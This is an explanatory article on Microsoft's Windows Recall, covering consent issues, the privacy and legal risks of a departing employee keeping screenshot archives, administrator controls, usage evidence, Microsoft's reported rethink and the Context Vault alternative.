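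In *Workplace discrimination another terrible thing Windows Recall might enable*, Bailey accepts that Recall may help people who have problems with memory or executive function (planning and keeping track of tasks). Bailey's condition is consent, and the rebuilt Recall formally meets it by being opt-in.

Informed consent is harder to get from the people Beaumont had in mind. Somebody with a poor memory may forget that Recall is running, or forget to pause it before paying for something. They may also rely on a relative who knows their PIN. Setting Recall up well would probably mean sitting down with them to exclude their bank's website and choose a short storage period, which takes much more explanation than a consent screen gives. Beaumont's idea is still only a proposal. He tested Recall's security and privacy, not whether it helps anyone with an impairment.

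### The departing employee

In April 2025, Beaumont illustrated his doubts about businesses using Recall with a scenario he put to his followers. An employee in a sensitive role falls out with her employer and leaves. She has been reading her work email and messages on her own computer ("bring your own device"). The employer revokes her access and takes back its equipment, but Recall has been running on her computer, so she still has six months of searchable screenshots of everything she worked on, including emails, documents, stills from Teams video calls and transcripts of what people said. Beaumont asked, "What does the employer do now?"

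He had described a simpler version in 2024, in which the employer's device-management software correctly removes all business data from the personal computer, but the former employee opens Recall, searches for the emails and pastes them elsewhere. Configuring Microsoft 365 not to store documents locally doesn't help either.

Six months is realistic if the employee keeps the default storage settings, though limited disk space may shorten it. The first version of Recall set aside 75 gigabytes on a 512-gigabyte drive. Beaumont thought twice that much space, on a larger drive, would hold well over six months of records, so an employee with a smaller laptop might leave with three or four months. The call transcripts would be included only if they had appeared on the screen.

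One of his followers suggested that the employer could wipe the device. Beaumont replied that this "just handwaves the problem away". He said most organisations that let staff use their own computers have no right to wipe them, and a malicious employee will already have removed the management software. Others concluded that companies using Windows would have to stop allowing personal computers and pay for work ones. That would largely solve the problem, but many small employers are trying to avoid that expense.

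A dishonest employee could always forward files or photograph the screen, but only while she still had access, and if she wanted material from before a quarrel, she usually had to copy it before the quarrel. With Recall she can decide afterwards. Martijn Vos, another of Beaumont's correspondents, thought Recall changed accidental leaks more. He wrote that stopping malicious leaks was almost impossible anyway, but Recall made accidental ones trivial. An employee who leaves on good terms and never thinks about Recall still has the company's documents at home, where an infostealer could find them.

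Some of what she keeps will be other people's personal data, such as customers' addresses or a colleague's sick note. Data protection laws generally require an employer to know where it holds this data and to delete it once it is no longer needed. An employer can't do either with snapshots on a computer it doesn't control and may not know about. If a customer asks for their data to be erased, the company could delete it from its own systems and tell them in good faith that it is gone, while copies remain in the snapshots.

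The archive could also matter in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over relevant documents. Stross pointed out that these could include emails sent in confidence and captured in somebody else's Recall archive. A former employee might still have pictures of old messages that the company deleted on a schedule. These can help the employee, for instance if she is claiming discrimination and the email that proves it is no longer on the server.

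It is unclear how far a court should trust such screenshots. Beaumont found that in the first version of Recall, the user, or any software the user ran, could change both the screenshots and the extracted text, with no log of the changes. Encryption should make this harder in the rebuilt version, but a lawyer would certainly ask whether the records had been altered.

### What administrators can control

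Microsoft has responded to companies' worries partly by arguing that Recall is worth having, and has reported productivity gains among its own staff. This is weak evidence for other workplaces, since Microsoft employees are unusually well placed to get the best out of a Windows feature and have some reason to like it.

The controls are a better answer, because Recall stays off a company's managed computers unless an administrator changes two separate policies, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. A company that owns its employees' computers is therefore fairly safe even if it does nothing. On the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows, administrators can also limit storage and exclude particular apps and websites.

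But Beaumont's departing employee was using her own computer. If she never enrolled it with the company, or removed the management software before she left, the policies don't apply to it. The employer would have to block access from unmanaged computers or protect each application separately, which Citrix says its software can do.

Administrators can also connect Recall to a data loss prevention product, which applies a company's rules about confidential material. Beaumont wrote that organisations can control specifically what Recall records if they pay for Microsoft Purview, and he objected to this as "upselling". He also found that the connection relied on undocumented features of Recall.

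Several of his readers compared it to a protection racket, because Microsoft had created the risk it was charging companies to reduce. One disagreed and liked the idea of using the confidentiality labels companies already put on their documents. Both views have merit. Labels are a sensible way to decide what Recall may save, and a company that already has Purview gains something useful. A company without it can use the basic policies to exclude a whole application, but they are a crude way to separate one confidential document from the harmless ones open in the same program.

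### How many people use it?

Posting as GossiTheDog, Beaumont wrote that he still had Recall on his development laptop and used it quite a lot through testing. Even so, he had started to get regular prompts to use it. "To me this strongly suggests people aren't actually using it," he wrote, and he thought Microsoft was trying to increase usage.

He may be right, but the prompts are weak evidence. He was already using Recall often when he received them, so Microsoft doesn't seem to have aimed them only at people who weren't using it. On the same day, Windows also prompted him to switch to Microsoft's browser and search engine. Microsoft promotes its products so freely that it would probably promote Recall whether or not people were using it.

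Fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, according to *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, a September 2026 article from the news site The BL:UF. The share using it must be lower, because owners have to opt in and most employers have to allow it first. Only Microsoft has the data to tell whether Recall is in use on nearly all of the eligible computers, nearly none, or somewhere in between.

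### The reported rethink

The best evidence so far that Recall had disappointed Microsoft comes from *You won*, an article by Zac Bowden published in Windows Central on 30 January 2026. Bowden, who had called the 2024 outrage somewhat overblown, cites unnamed people familiar with the company's plans. They told him that Microsoft was reviewing its AI features in Windows 11 after months of complaints and believed Recall "in its current implementation, has failed". He understood that the company wanted to develop the idea further and might drop the name, though he described this as unconfirmed.

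Bowden gives no usage figures. *Microsoft reevaluating approach to AI in Windows 11* reproduces a shorter version, in which he wrote that Recall had "failed to resonate with users" and that Microsoft still thought the concept strong. That sounds more like a judgement about popularity than about security. Microsoft's on-the-record statement was vaguer and didn't mention Recall. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 will have fewer issues, less AI, and better performance* (2026) quotes Pavan Davuluri, the president of Windows, promising to improve performance and reliability in response to customers' complaints.

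Beaumont wrote in early 2026 that Microsoft was "saying internally that Microsoft Recall has failed". This is close to Bowden's report but omits its words about the current implementation, which make Bowden's claim much milder. Beaumont has had good contacts before. In June 2024 he announced that Microsoft was about to pull Recall, the day before it did. But his 2026 post doesn't point to a source of his own, so it is safer not to count it as a second confirmation.

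Recall stayed in Windows, whatever Microsoft was saying internally. Beaumont was still finding ways into its database in March, and the press was still using its old name in the autumn.

### Context Vault

By then Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, also known as Context Vault, a similar app that doesn't watch the screen. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes it as an AI memory app in which users save selected content and search it later. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) adds that they search it through a chat window.

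One of Beaumont's followers had asked for much the same thing in June 2024, suggesting a "remember this" button on the taskbar in place of constant recording. With manual saving, a disappearing message or a card number enters the archive only if a user chooses to save it. This is less useful to the busy manager, because the page people most want to find again is often one they didn't think worth saving. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes Context Vault as unlikely to persuade people who are sceptical of AI.

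Context Vault may also lack a real strength of Recall, which keeps its snapshots on the user's computer. WinFuture describes the new app as a cloud program, so what people choose to save may end up on Microsoft's servers. As of late October 2026, the app had no launch date.
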